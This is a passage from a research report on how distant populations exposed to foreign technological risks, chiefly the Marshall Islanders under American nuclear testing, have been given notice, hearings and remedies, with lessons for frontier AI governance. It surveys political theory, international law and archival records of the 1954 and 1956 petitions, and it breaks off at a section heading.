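# How distant populations exposed to other people's technological risks have been heard, and what follows for frontier AI

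## Who the distant exposed are and what it means to be heard

Many technologies create risks for people who have no say in decisions about them. Fallout from a weapons test drifts over islands whose inhabitants cannot vote in the country that built the bomb. Executives on one continent set the safety budget of a factory on another. Since the 1940s, people in this position have petitioned, objected at hearings, sued and claimed compensation. Governments, courts and companies have left long records of their responses. Artificial intelligence has recently raised the same problem, because developers in a few countries build the most capable systems and people everywhere may live with the consequences.

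Two communities that the United States exposed to radioactive fallout in the 1950s had very different experiences. Early in 1955 the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American bomb programme, had a booklet for people near the Nevada Test Site, *Atomic Test Effects in the Nevada Test Site Region* (1955). In it, the agency told them that it had fired 31 devices there since January 1951, that a new series would begin in mid-February, and that flash, blast and fallout could reach them. The test manager called them "active participants" in the programme, and much of the booklet concerned "the exposure you may be asked to accept". The decision to hold the tests had already been made, but anyone with a question could contact a radiation monitor.

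A year earlier, on 1 March 1954, the United States had detonated Castle Bravo, a 15-megaton hydrogen bomb, at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. The military had moved islanders away before earlier tests. It prepared Bravo in secret and moved nobody beforehand, according to the Arms Control Association, an American research and advocacy group. The wind carried the fallout to Rongelap and other inhabited atolls, where children reportedly played in the snow-like debris, as the United Nations human rights office (OHCHR) recounts in *Addressing the challenges and barriers to the full realization and enjoyment* (2024). American forces took two to three days to evacuate Rongelap. They never evacuated Ailuk, another atoll in the fallout's path, because officials judged the effort too great for the likely health risk.

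Neither community could stop a test. The booklet was still of some practical use, because its readers could open their windows before a blast, stay indoors until the fallout weakened, or wash it off. The people of Rongelap had no such instructions.

### Distance from the decision

A distant exposed population is a group of people who bear a risk from a technology but have no ordinary political or ownership power over the decision that creates it. "Distant" refers to their separation from the decision, and geographic distance matters much less. They can nearly always petition, protest or look for an ally, but they lack the ordinary forms of power, which are a vote for the officials who decide, an office among them, or shares in the company.

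The state of origin is the state under whose authority someone decides on the activity or carries it out. An affected state is one whose people or territory the activity may harm. Both terms are adapted from "Party of origin" and "affected Party" in the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) *Convention on Environmental Impact Assessment in a Transboundary Context* (2017). The treaty, commonly called the Espoo Convention, dates from 1991, and the 2017 text is its current edition.

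Distance takes three main forms, and each leaves people with different means of making themselves heard.

A foreign neighbour lives across a border from the hazard, for example in a town a few kilometres from another country's reactor. The townspeople cannot vote in the country that issues the permit, but their own government can negotiate for them. The Espoo Convention serves people in this position. It covers harm in one member state from an activity that physically originates in another, but excludes impacts "exclusively of a global nature".

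A subject people lives under the state that creates the hazard but has no vote in it. The usual examples are colonies and trust territories, which one state administered under United Nations supervision. In January 1946 the United States chose Bikini for its nuclear tests and asked the inhabitants to leave for a time, for "the good of mankind and to end all world wars". In March it moved 167 of them to another atoll, and the community has never been able to return for good. The Marshall Islands became a trust territory in April 1947 and remained one until 1986. According to OHCHR, the United States had a duty as administrator to protect the islanders' health and rights. The state of origin was therefore also the government that ought to have spoken for the people at risk, and the Marshallese had to petition the United Nations instead, in 1954 and 1956.

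A community can also depend on decisions that a company makes abroad even when it lives under its own government and the factory is in its own country. In December 1984 toxic gas escaped from a pesticide plant in the Indian city of Bhopal and killed thousands of people. The gas did not cross a border, but the plant was partly controlled from abroad, because Union Carbide, an American corporation, held most of the shares in the Indian company that ran it. The people of Bhopal could at least vote for the governments that licensed and inspected the plant. After the disaster India's government claimed the right to sue for them under *parens patriae*, a legal doctrine that lets a state sue on behalf of people it considers unable to protect their own interests.

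Utah's downwinders fit none of these forms. A downwinder is a person living where fallout from nuclear tests landed. The Department of Justice's *Radiation Exposure Compensation Act*, a guide for claimants, uses the term more narrowly for people who developed certain cancers after presumed exposure. The department now counts all of Utah as an affected area. Utah's downwinders were citizens of the country that exposed them. They voted for its Congress and could sue in its courts, so they are not strictly a distant exposed population, even if a few sparsely populated counties had little influence over a national weapons programme. They are useful mainly as a comparison, because the same government exposed both them and a group that could not vote in the same decade.

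The vote seems to have helped the downwinders late, if at all. They and others sued the government for failing to warn them, and appellate courts dismissed the suits, as the Department of Justice acknowledged in an earlier version of its guide. Lawmakers then apologised to the people the tests had exposed and provided payments, now $100,000 for a qualifying downwinder, in the U.S. Congress' *Radiation Exposure Compensation Act* (2025), the amended text of a law first passed in 1990. The same law rules out payment on Marshall Islands claims that fall under a separate settlement between the two governments. The vote may not explain the whole difference, though. The devices that the United States had fired in Nevada by 1955 were all well under 100 kilotons, so Bravo was more than 150 times as powerful as any of them.

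Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, which a small number of developers build. A single general-purpose model can write software, draft a contract or answer a medical question, so nobody can list all its uses in advance. The host state, which is the state of origin for AI, is where a developer is based and answers to regulators. People elsewhere depend on a foreign company, as the people of Bhopal did, but their own government may have no local plant to license or inspect.

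Whether any of these people should have a say is debatable. The all-affected principle holds that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it, though "a say" can mean anything from very little influence to a great deal.

### Five levels

An official who sat through a community's meeting can say in good faith that he heard the people there, and they can sincerely disagree because nothing changed. To distinguish between such claims, this report uses five levels of being heard.

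| Level | What it means | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Someone tells people of the activity and its risks while the decision is still open | A dated letter, broadcast or publication |
| Hearing | People have a chance to put objections or requests to those who decide | Petitions, minutes, files of comments |
| Reasoned answer | Those who decide reply with what they accept or refuse, and why | The reply itself |
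| Influence | The decision changes, and the change can be traced to what the exposed people said | Drafts and internal papers from before and after |
| Remedy | Compensation, care, clean-up, apology or prosecution follows harm | Payments, medical programmes, judgments |

The distinction between being heard and having influence is old. *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (Arnstein, 1969), an essay on American city planning, ranks arrangements by how much power they give citizens. Informing and consultation are on the middle rungs, where citizens may "hear and be heard" but cannot make the powerful heed them. One rung higher, citizens may advise, but the powerholders keep the right to decide. The five levels are more modest, since each is an event, or a failure to act, that a researcher can look for in a file.

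In a hypothetical case, a government plans to build an ammonia store on its bank of a border river, across from a foreign town of 4,000 people. In January it sends the town the plans and a map of the worst leak its engineers can foresee. This counts as notice because the permit isn't due until June. If the permit office accepts comments only from its own country's citizens, the town has notice but no hearing.

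Suppose instead that the office lets everyone in, and 300 townspeople come in March to ask for a site two kilometres inland. If the office grants the permit in June and nobody writes back, the townspeople have had a hearing but no reasoned answer. If the office writes back to refuse, explaining that the inland site would put the tanks beside a school, they have a reasoned answer, perhaps a good one, but no influence. Influence would require the store to move, or at least the tanks to shrink, because of what the townspeople said. If the engineers had already chosen the inland site in December for fear of floods, the town would get the site it asked for but would still have had no influence. And if the tanks leak ten years later and the government pays for hospital care, the townspeople have a remedy, which they could have had without a hearing, a reasoned answer or influence.

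By these levels, Nevada residents in 1955 received a warning about the test series, which is less than notice. They learned a good deal from the booklet, but the Atomic Energy Commission had already decided on the series, which was days or weeks away. (Single shots were different, since managers could still postpone one for bad weather.) The content also fell short. The Commission assured readers that nobody nearby had received a hazardous amount of radiation, but the U.S. Congress later found that fallout from the tests had exposed people to radiation "presumed to have generated an excess of cancers". This is a legal presumption, not a count of cases, but it is hard to reconcile with the assurance. The Commission's *Atomic tests in Nevada* (1957) ran to 59 pages, but a longer publication still does not give notice if it understates the risk or comes after the decision.

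Governments that want to make some of these levels routine usually turn to the environmental impact assessment, a study of a project's likely effects prepared before the authorities approve it. The process usually includes a period for public comment, and the study may also cover ways to reduce the damage and alternatives, including not building at all. The UNECE treaty extends the practice across borders. On paper, the affected state's public gets notice and an opportunity to comment equivalent to that of the home public. The state of origin still makes the decision, though it must take "due account" of the comments. It must send the final decision and the reasons for it to the affected state, but the treaty does not oblige it to send them to the people who commented.

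### Cases that ended badly

The evidence on how these levels work in practice is uneven. Philosophers and lawyers argue about what outsiders are owed, but their arguments are not evidence of what any official did. Archives hold petitions, replies and sometimes internal memoranda. They are the best source on influence, but states can withhold them for decades. When the Marshall Islands petitioned Congress in 2000, 42 years after the last test there, it cited newly declassified information. Comparisons between countries can reveal what is missing from a single archive, although no two countries differ in only one respect. Court and claims records show what a claimant proved or a government paid, but only in the categories the law allowed. Treaty compliance files cover only the disputes that someone brought. Studies that code many cases of public participation can find patterns, but they lose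 most of the detail about who said what to whom. Incidents with frontier AI are recent, and outsiders often depend on the developers' own accounts.

Nearly all the famous cases became famous because they ended badly, which weakens them as evidence. Geddes (1990), in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, showed the effect of this kind of selection with an example from economic development. Scholars had looked at a few fast-growing countries (Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico), noticed that all of them kept labour under control, and concluded that repressing labour helped growth. Geddes scored a much wider set of developing countries from 1, for free unions and legal strikes, to 4, for unions that were illegal or wholly under state control. She then compared the scores with growth in income per head between 1960 and 1982. Among East Asian countries alone, differences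 in repression accounted for 56 per cent of the variation in growth. In the wider sample the figure was 7 per cent, and the slope was slightly negative. Slow-growing countries repressed labour just as often as fast-growing ones. Geddes did not claim to have refuted the theory, which a simple two-variable test cannot do, but she argued that the original cases could never have supported it.

Someone who studies only the Bravo nuclear test and the Bhopal gas leak may conclude that the harm happened because nobody listened. Testing that idea requires projects where officials ignored the neighbours and nothing went wrong, and others where officials listened carefully and disaster still happened, but few people write histories of either kind.

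The same selection leaves out successes. If townspeople persuade an authority to move a dangerous plant and it never leaks, there is no disaster to remember. A collection of disasters will therefore contain too few cases where people had influence, much as the East Asian sample contained too few slow-growing economies, and it will probably make hearings look less effective than they are.

How much selection bias matters depends on the claim. One well-documented case is enough to show that a government can hear people out and change nothing, but we can't conclude that hearings seldom change anything from famous disasters alone, however many we study. Collier and Mahoney (1996), in *Insights and Pitfalls*, agreed that case-study researchers should worry about selection bias, and also found that the debate is sometimes confused by misunderstandings about what the outcome is and which cases make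 the right comparison.

Better rules for choosing cases help up to a point. Pluemper, Troeger and Neumayer (2019) compared such rules and found that the best rule's estimate of the average effect was almost a hundred times closer to the truth than the worst rule's. But even the best rules were fairly reliable only under certain conditions, including that the cause under study had a strong effect relative to chance and other causes. A small island people's petition against a superpower's weapons programme is unlikely to have such a strong effect.

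There is also rarely a comparison case in which the same people were not heard. We can't observe, for example, what would have happened if the Marshall Islanders had not petitioned. If a government tightens its precautions after a petition, it may be responding to the petition, to the accident that prompted it, or to protests elsewhere. The closest substitutes are documents in which an official gives the reason for a change when making it, and imperfect comparisons such as Utah with the Marshall Islands.

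## Arguments and legal rules on giving outsiders a say

Philosophers and lawyers have mostly studied what outsiders are due, such as whether the people of Rongelap ought to have had a say in the Bravo test, rather than whether a say would have protected them. Philosophers still disagree about who should take part in a decision. Courts have settled a good deal about what governments owe each other, but much less about what they owe people across the border.

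### A vote for everyone affected

A democracy cannot decide by vote who its voters are, because someone would first have to decide who votes on that, and so on without end. The all-affected principle offers a way out by giving people the right to take part in decisions that affect them. The American political scientist Robert Dahl gave the usual modern version in 1970, as Fung and Gray recount in *The All-Affected Principle*. Dahl thought it was very likely the best general principle of inclusion anyone would find, but he was uneasy about its consequences. A friend in Latin America had told him, half seriously, that people there should vote in American elections because the results mattered so much to them.

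The principle is most attractive where leaving people out seems plainly wrong. Miller (2020), in *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem*, gives two stock examples: women before they could vote, and the neighbours of a state that tests nuclear weapons close to its border. Both groups live with decisions they cannot influence, but democrats generally believe that people should govern themselves.

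In "Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives" (2007), the political philosopher Robert Goodin concluded that everyone whom a decision could possibly affect has a right to take part in it. Lagerspetz (2015), in *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle*, reconstructs the argument before attacking its conclusion. Suppose a government must put a weapons range near one of two islands, and only the people whom the decision actually affects may take part. Only the residents of the island it picks would have that right, so nobody could tell who should take part until the decision had been made. Yet both communities had something to lose from the start.

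That is a very large group, because the government usually has more than two options. It could have spent the same money and time on something else that benefited other people, so almost anyone might gain or lose from its choice. Goodin accepted this conclusion and wrote that, in principle, there are good grounds to give "virtually everyone a vote on virtually everything virtually everywhere in the world". He admitted that this was impractical and asked which workable arrangements would come closest.

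Lagerspetz thinks this defeats the purpose of the principle, which people adopted to work out where one electorate should end and another begin. Goodin's ideal world has no such boundaries. Any workable version needs them, and the principle doesn't determine where they should go. The largest workable group isn't necessarily the next best. If there are good reasons not to let the whole world decide about a village's well, some of them probably also count against letting the whole country decide.

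Goodin also argued that including too many people does no harm, since voters with nothing at stake would vote at random and cancel each other out. Lagerspetz tests this with an example in which 1,000 affected people vote alongside one million unaffected people. If the million split evenly, the 1,000 decide the outcome. But people often vote on trivial interests, mistakes or old prejudices, and even a slight bias among the million can outvote a small group. If 50.1 per cent of them vote against the 1,000, their majority of 2,000 is enough to defeat the smaller group even when it is unanimous. Even if the million all voted by tossing fair coins, a unanimous 1,000 would lose about one time in six. A vote in American elections would have given a community as small as Bikini's almost no influence.

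Miller similarly objects that those who want to admit outsiders often assume that this will change the outcome in the outsiders' favour. The existing majority may instead carry on as before, or even harden its position. Philosophical argument can establish that a government owes outsiders a vote or a hearing, but whether either would protect them depends on how officials and voters behave.

Miller himself thinks that people whose interests are at stake can usually demand only due consideration. A selection committee's decision matters a great deal to a job applicant, but nobody thinks she should sit on the committee. Miller thinks people should sometimes also have a chance to put their case directly and, more rarely, should join the body that decides. In the terms used earlier, Miller would often accept a hearing, or officials who weigh the outsiders' interests without one.

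Many defenders of the principle would also accept forms of influence short of a vote. Fung and Gray include speaking at a council, marching in protest and belonging to a union, along with rules that require officials to review how a decision affects others. They also consider giving people influence in proportion to how much a decision affects them. At its most modest, they suggest, the principle could mean only that someone should investigate when a decision badly affects people who have no influence over it.

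The problem of who counts as affected is much less serious for these weaker claims. Each additional voter dilutes the votes of the rest, so a mistake about who belongs in the electorate can leave the exposed people outvoted. A warning sent to 5,000 people who turn out to be safe wastes some postage and may cause needless worry. Goodin's argument from possible effects is therefore more useful for deciding whom to notify than who may vote, provided officials set some threshold of likelihood and severity.

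### A say for those under a state's orders

The all-subjected principle is narrower. It gives a right to participate to everyone a state forces to obey its laws, because those people should be able to see themselves as having made the laws. Many political theorists hoped that this principle would keep the electorate close to its present size.

Abizadeh (2008), in *Democratic Theory and Border Coercion*, reached a more radical conclusion, that foreigners are entitled to take part in setting a state's border controls because those controls coerce them as well as citizens. He argued that coercion always intrudes on a person's autonomy by subjecting her to someone else's will. A democratic state must therefore justify its coercion to everyone it coerces, through a political process in which they can take part. Even perfectly fair laws would fail this test if a benevolent autocrat imposed them.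 Abizadeh did not reject the all-affected principle, but argued that his conclusion did not depend on it.

In *Why Immigration Controls Are Not Coercive* (2010), Miller replied that keeping someone from doing one particular thing is prevention rather than coercion, and that prevention need not undermine autonomy and creates no right to a democratic say. Abizadeh answered in *Democratic Legitimacy and State Coercion* (2010) with the example of a man whom an acquaintance threatens to kill if he eats at a certain Thai restaurant. He can eat anywhere else, but she has plainly coerced him. Abizadeh added that most criminal law works by prevention, including the law against murder, so Miller's distinction would exempt a vast number of laws from democratic justification. *Democratic Legitimacy and Coercively Enforced Borders* defends a different limit on the argument, that a state owes democratic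 justification only to people who are under its coercion involuntarily and indefinitely.

Goodin doubts that basing the right to vote on coercion would keep the electorate small. In a chapter in Fung and Gray's *Subjection, Interaction, Power, and Domination* (2024), he pointed out that states claim the right to prosecute foreigners abroad who counterfeit their currency or plan terrorism. If being subject to a law entitles a person to vote on it, a great many foreigners are entitled to vote. Miller thinks this stretches the idea of subjection too far. He argues that few people outside the United States have ever shaped their lives around American criminal law, and that a state that applies its laws too widely abroad should stop doing so rather than give a vote to everyone subject to them.

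A subject people such as the Marshall Islanders had a strong claim to a say on almost any version of the coercion view. The view gives a much weaker claim to a foreign town beside a reactor, because the neighbouring state neither commands the townspeople nor threatens to punish them, even though an accident could kill them. This is a serious gap, because many technological risks reach people without anyone giving them orders. Goodin and Arrhenius (2024), in *Enfranchising all subjected*, concluded that the all-subjected principle needs to be supplemented by the all-affected principle, and might work best as part of it.

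### Governments as the voice of their people

Many of these difficulties would disappear if governments spoke for their own people. Miller defends rules negotiated between states, even when no global electorate controls those rules. He believes democracy works best among people who make many decisions together, because those who lose one vote can expect to win others, and members who feel some solidarity look for outcomes everyone can accept. Foreigners admitted only to vote on one reactor would not get either benefit.

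A government can also prevent hold-up, in which one person uses a veto to extract a price for agreeing. Suppose a plant would earn $10 million and cost each of its 100 neighbours $20,000. The owner could compensate them all for $2 million and keep $8 million. But if every neighbour has a veto, two of them might each demand $5 million, and the plant would never open, even though it could have left everyone better off. A government that negotiates for all 100 can accept a reasonable offer. It also has diplomats and lawyers, and it can bring cases in international courts that are closed to private individuals, as Australia and New Zealand did over French nuclear tests in the Pacific.

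A government's consent can stand in for that of the people at risk only if the government represents them. A foreign minister might drop her objection to a reactor across the border in exchange for cheap electricity for the capital, although the danger falls on a border district whose people speak another language and vote for the opposition. The state would then have agreed without the consent of the people at risk. The Marshallese were in a worse position because the state that administered their islands was also the one testing the bombs.

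### Limits and liability in place of a say

Outsiders might not need a say if the people who decide could not harm them, an approach Saunders (2012) defends in *Defining the demos*. We forbid people to injure their neighbours, but we don't give the neighbours a vote on how they live. In the same way, a democracy could govern itself as it liked, provided it imposed no harm on outsiders. Saunders sees a case for widening the electorate only where harm cannot be avoided.

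A more permissive version lets the activity go ahead and makes the operator pay for any harm. Nobody has to predict who will be affected, because injured people come forward afterwards, and no single objector can block a useful project. Liability can also encourage operators to prevent accidents. Suppose an accident would do $100 million of damage, and a $3 million safety system would cut its probability from 5 per cent to 1 per cent. The system would reduce expected damages by $4 million, so an operator that must pay for all the damage has good reason to buy it.

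The incentive fails if the operator can't pay. A company with only $40 million to lose saves just $1.6 million in expected payments by installing the same system, so it is cheaper to take the risk and go bankrupt if the accident happens. Victims must also prove what caused their injuries, which is hard when a cancer appears decades after exposure. Money can't bring back the dead, and no settlement has allowed the people of Bikini to return home permanently. Liability works best for damage that appears quickly, is easy to trace and can be priced, such as a ruined crop. For other harms, it is a poor substitute for warning people and listening to them beforehand.

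### What states owe other states

International law on harm across borders began with a dispute over fumes from a smelter at Trail, British Columbia, which damaged farms and forests in Washington State. Canada and the United States went to arbitration, and the Trail Smelter tribunal awarded the United States $78,000 in 1938. In its final decision in 1941, the tribunal held that no state may let fumes from its territory do serious damage in another, if clear and convincing evidence proves the injury. It also imposed operating controls on the smelter. The farmers who suffered the damage were not parties to the case, and Canada owed its duty to the United States rather than to them.

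The Stockholm Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1972, generalised the rule. Its Principle 21 allows states to exploit their own resources as they choose but requires them to ensure that activities under their jurisdiction or control do not damage the environment of other states or of areas that belong to no state. The declaration was not binding, but the International Court of Justice, the United Nations' main court, later recognised the duty as part of general international law. Principle 21 protects states and shared spaces such as the high seas, but gives individuals no right to object.

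In 2001 the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, turned this broad duty into a procedure. Its articles on the prevention of transboundary harm apply to lawful activities that risk significant harm through their physical consequences, including activities with a small chance of causing disaster. The state of origin should assess the risk before it authorises the activity, notify any state likely to be affected, and wait up to six months for a reply. If the two governments then fail to agree, the state of origin must take the other's interests into account but may still go ahead.

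Governments owe most of these duties to each other, but under Article 13 the states concerned should also tell the public likely to be affected, on both sides of a border, about the activity and its dangers, and find out what people think. The states don't have to send them a reasoned answer. The United Nations has never made the articles into a treaty, so they bind states only where they reflect existing law.

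Argentina tried to rely on Article 13 in a dispute over pulp mills. The River Uruguay forms the border between Argentina and Uruguay, and a 1975 treaty governs how they use it. In 2005 Uruguay authorised one of the world's largest pulp mills on its bank over strenuous Argentine objections (Payne 2010), and the mill began operating in November 2007. In *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay (Argentina v. Uruguay)* (2010), the International Court of Justice held that Uruguay had breached its procedural duties to cooperate with Argentina and their joint river commission while planning the mills, but had not breached its substantive duties to protect the environment by letting the large mill be built and run.

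The judgment's main contribution to general law was to hold that a state must carry out an environmental impact assessment when a planned industrial activity may cause significant harm across a border, even if no treaty requires one. The judges left each state to decide what its assessment should contain. Maljean-Dubois and Richard (2017), in *The International Court of Justice's Judgement of 20 April 2010*, counted the clarification of this duty among the judgment's important and welcome contributions.

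Argentina also argued that Uruguay was obliged to consult the people living near the mill. It cited Article 13, the Espoo Convention (which neither country had joined) and a set of United Nations environmental guidelines. In *Pulp Mills (Judgment)*, the International Court of Justice rejected this claim, finding that none of these instruments created a legal obligation to consult the affected populations. The judges also found that Uruguay had consulted people on both banks of the river.

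The judges declined to derive a government's duty to consult people across a border from the Commission's articles or from general guidelines, so a foreign resident had no right to a hearing on those grounds. They did not say that international law never requires such consultation, and a treaty can certainly require it.

The ruling also did little for Argentina. The judges held that declaring the breach was a sufficient remedy, and the mill kept running. The judgment is good evidence of what Uruguay owed Argentina, but not of whether proper notice would have moved the mill, because nobody knows what Uruguay would have done if it had consulted Argentina in time.

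The court set out the order of the steps in 2015, when it decided two joined cases between Costa Rica and Nicaragua. A government must first check whether a project risks significant harm across the border. If it does, the government must make a full assessment, and if the assessment confirms the risk, it must notify and consult the other state where this is needed to work out how to prevent the harm. Costa Rica had broken the law by building a road along the San Juan River without an assessment, even though Nicaragua failed to prove that the road had done significant harm. Governments again owed these duties to each other, and a village on the river had no claim of its own under them.

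In its 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, the International Court of Justice applied the duty of prevention to the climate system, where emissions from every country mix and no single neighbour is the victim. It held that states owe this duty to the international community as a whole, so a state can complain of a breach even if it has suffered no special injury. That could help people whose own government will not speak for them, if another government will. The court also held that states have human rights duties in protecting the climate, which they owe directly to people. But the opinion is not binding, and it gives individuals abroad no general right to a hearing before a government licenses a power station.

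### Free, prior and informed consent

The strongest existing standard for giving exposed people a say is free, prior and informed consent, which applies to Indigenous peoples. It means that a community agrees without pressure, before the decision, and with an honest account of what the project will do. A government that follows this standard deals directly with the community and in some cases must stop the project if the community refuses.

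The main source of the principle of free, prior and informed consent is the United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which the General Assembly adopted in 2007. Under the declaration, governments should not relocate indigenous peoples, or store hazardous materials on their lands, without this consent. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights went further that year in a case brought by the Saramaka people of Suriname, holding that the government had to obtain their consent for large development projects that would have a major impact on their territory.

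The American request to the people of Bikini would not have met the standard. It came too late to affect the choice of atoll, and nobody asked them to accept the permanent loss of their home.

The declaration's wording is weaker for most other projects. Governments must consult "in order to obtain" consent, and they disagree with indigenous peoples about what happens if consent is refused. Many governments read the phrase as a duty to seek consent in good faith, which would leave the final decision with them. The declaration is also not a treaty. An older treaty, the International Labour Organization's Convention 169 of 1989, is binding, but only about two dozen states have joined it. It also allows relocation without consent in some circumstances if the government follows set procedures.

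Consent by a community also avoids some of the hold-up problem, since one household can't block a project that the rest have accepted. But the community's leaders may agree to something that a minority of members fear, or a company may win over only the leaders. Someone also has to decide who speaks for the community, which is the boundary problem on a smaller scale.

The standard is also hard to apply to people who are scattered or difficult to identify in advance. A mining company can usually find out whose land it wants to mine, but fallout from a nuclear test may land on any of a dozen atolls, depending on the wind. Requiring consent from every community within reach would in practice forbid the test. Many people would welcome that result for a hydrogen bomb, but they might be less willing to let any one community within reach of a vaccine factory or a power station refuse on behalf of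 all the others. Non-indigenous communities, whether in Utah, in Bhopal or across a river from a foreign reactor, have no such right to refuse.

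## The Marshall Islanders' petitions of 1954 and 1956 in the archives

The Marshall Islanders had no right to refuse the American tests, but as residents of a trust territory they could petition the Trusteeship Council, a United Nations body of twelve governments, half of which ran trust territories themselves. They did so in 1954 and 1956, and the United States had to answer in public. It has since declassified many of its internal letters on the subject, so we can compare what officials told the islanders with what they told each other.

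### Writing the petition

Dwight Heine, the superintendent of schools in the Marshall Islands, was on a government ship at Kwajalein when Bravo exploded on 1 March 1954. He saw a flash, and then the ship shook. When it reached Utirik the next day, people paddled out to ask whether a war had started. Heine began planning a protest on the way home to Majuro, where he learned that fallout had contaminated Utirik and Rongelap.

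His account comes from four Associated Press stories by Bill Waugh. The news agency submitted them to the Atomic Energy Commission for review before publication, and Southwick (1954), a Commission press officer, circulated them to colleagues in *A.P. Story on Marshallese Natives*. Waugh wrote that nobody had put pressure on him or the people he interviewed. He also greatly admired the American relief effort, which makes the criticisms he recorded more believable.

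Heine wrote the petition with Atlan Anien, a teacher, working almost daily for nearly a month. They wrote down other people's ideas, read United Nations pamphlets to see how petitioners phrased things, and asked Americans, without saying why, how to address a petition. Heine thought the draft used the word "dangers" too often and found "lethal" in a dictionary as a substitute. They didn't tell Maynard Neas, the acting district administrator, because they feared getting him into trouble. They finished on 20 April, and Heine posted the petition two days later, when the next plane was due.

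The United States Mission to the United Nations' *Petition from the Marshallese People* (1954) carried the text to Washington. The petition bore 111 signatures, eleven for the members of a committee that acted for the Marshallese Congress between sessions and 100 from other citizens. Relatives signed for three of the committee members, including Amata Kabua, who was at college in Hawaii. The signatories were about 1 per cent of a population of some 11,000. The writers offered to collect more signatures but explained that a ship would need about three months to visit all the atolls, and by then the Council's summer session would have been over. The United States also had three more bombs to fire in that year's series.

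The petition began by praising the American administration as "by far the most agreeable one in our memory". It then described the burns, nausea, hair loss and low blood counts on the two atolls, and asked the United States to stop the tests at once. If the tests were "absolutely necessary" for the good of all the world's people, and could not take place elsewhere, the islanders made four further requests:

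- all possible precautions, including moving people and their valuables to safety before each explosion;
- safety instruction for everyone in the area;
- money for the land, houses and belongings of anyone who had to move;
- training for Marshallese medical practitioners and health aides in detecting and avoiding danger.

Much of the petition was about land. "Take away their land and their spirits go also," the petitioners wrote. The Japanese had taken the best parts of six atolls for fortifications, and the Americans had since taken Bikini and Enewetak for tests and kept Kwajalein for the military.

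Frank Midkiff, the American high commissioner for the territory, flew in and suggested that the petitioners send a softer message to Henry Cabot Lodge, the American ambassador to the United Nations, saying they were sure everything necessary was being done for their welfare. Heine told Waugh that they would answer politely but would not send that message. Schoolchildren circulated a much milder petition, which went to Midkiff instead.

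### Heine in New York

The United States had sent two Marshallese to the United Nations in 1953, but Heine said the State Department had told them there was no money for a trip in 1954. The United States then brought Heine to New York after all, as a member of its own delegation. Bugher (1954), an Atomic Energy Commission official on that delegation, reported in *Consideration by the United Nations Trusteeship Council* that this was the only way to provide transport. The American delegate, Mason Sears, told the Council that Heine was free to give his own opinions.

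Heine answered questions on 9 July before the Council's six-member Committee on Petitions. In a statement that the United States Mission to the United Nations (1954) released to the press, he again asked the United States to stop the tests or at least be more careful. He had read that New York police had arrested several people for setting off fire-crackers on the Fourth of July, and he wrote that the hydrogen bomb was a "super-fire-cracker" and needed "super-safety rules".

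An American diplomat later praised Heine as an effective spokesman for the islanders, the American administration and the "free world". We can't know whether he would have been blunter if someone else had paid his fare. But he repeated the demand to stop the tests in a statement that the American mission distributed.

India's objection was mainly legal. The trusteeship agreement allowed the United States to close parts of the territory for security reasons, but India denied that this covered hydrogen bomb tests, which it thought incompatible with the duty to protect the islanders' health and resources. The Americans replied that the United Nations had approved the agreement in 1947 knowing about the 1946 tests at Bikini, and that the territory was supposed to help maintain international peace. The minutes of the UN Trusteeship Council's debate on 13 July, *Examination of conditions in the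 Trust Territory of the Pacific Islands*, record that Syria's delegate supported going to the International Court of Justice so that the decision would not rest solely on political motives.

The committee could not agree on any of three draft resolutions, and all three went to the full Council. Gerig, a State Department official, recorded the votes in *Trusteeship Council Action on the Marshallese Petition Concerning Nuclear Tests*.

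| Sponsor | Main proposal | Committee (for–against–abstaining) | Full Council (for–against–abstaining) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | The United States should stop the tests | 1–3–2 | 1–9–2 |
| India | Ask the Court whether the tests were lawful, and hold none meanwhile | 2–3–1 | 2–7–3 on the main paragraphs |
| Belgium, France and Britain | If the United States considers more tests necessary, it should take strict precautions | 3–3–0 | 9–3–0 |

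Nine members voted for the draft that passed, including all six governments that ran trust territories. A British minister told Parliament that, under the resolution, if the United States thought more tests necessary for world peace and security, it should ensure that they did not endanger any inhabitants again, and its precautions should include those the petitioners had requested (Hansard, 1954). Another minister reported that November that the United States had accepted this recommendation (Hansard, 1954). Newspapers took the resolution as permission. In New Zealand, the *Press* article *U.N. Approves U.S. Tests* (1954) reported that the Council had recommended continuing the tests if the United States considered them necessary.

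### The demand to stop

The State Department's *Marshallese Petition* (1954) is a draft answer that four American agencies, including the State Department and the Atomic Energy Commission, agreed on in May 1954. The agencies called the islanders' requests "eminently reasonable and valuable" but would not promise to stop the tests, which they considered necessary for peace and security. *The United States position regarding the petition of certain Marshall Islands inhabitants*, also from the State Department, records that the American mission in New York substantially revised the draft before publishing a statement on 14 May, so the draft is better evidence of what the agencies thought than of what the islanders read.

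In July Sears called the petition "reasonable and helpful", then said it was essentially about whether the Americans had taken enough care. This reading was convenient because it treated the fallback requests as the main ones and left out the demand to stop the tests.

Early in 1956 the Marshallese learned officially that more tests were coming. Committee members raised the matter on 8 March with a visiting United Nations mission in Majuro. The mission asked whether the islanders wanted the Council to hear about it immediately, and the committee put its complaint in writing the next day. In *Petitions of the Marshallese and Related Actions*, the Atomic Energy Commission's secretary, McCool (1956), sent the commissioners this second petition with a draft American reply. The islanders wrote that the United States had not heeded their first request and that "another test will soon be made".

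The draft reply was again a refusal, but it gave reasons. The drafters wrote that President Eisenhower had made the decision himself, that the Soviet threat made testing necessary until the powers agreed on disarmament, and that no other technically suitable site offered such complete safeguards. They also borrowed the petitioners' words, calling the tests "absolutely necessary for the eventual well-being of all the people of this world".

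In 1954 the islanders had made that a condition but not said who should judge whether it was met. The Americans judged it themselves, and used the islanders' wording to justify the tests the islanders opposed. The fallback requests may still have been sensible. Heine told Waugh that the tests might have to continue and that the petition offered satisfactory alternatives. A demand only to stop the tests would probably have failed too, and would have given the Council no list of precautions to endorse.

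The answer gave reasons but was hard to challenge. Its drafters called the search for other sites exhaustive but named none of the places they had rejected. India's delegate, V. K. Krishna Menon, also objected to the mention of Eisenhower, because delegates could criticise a government but could not freely comment on a head of state.

### The four fallback requests

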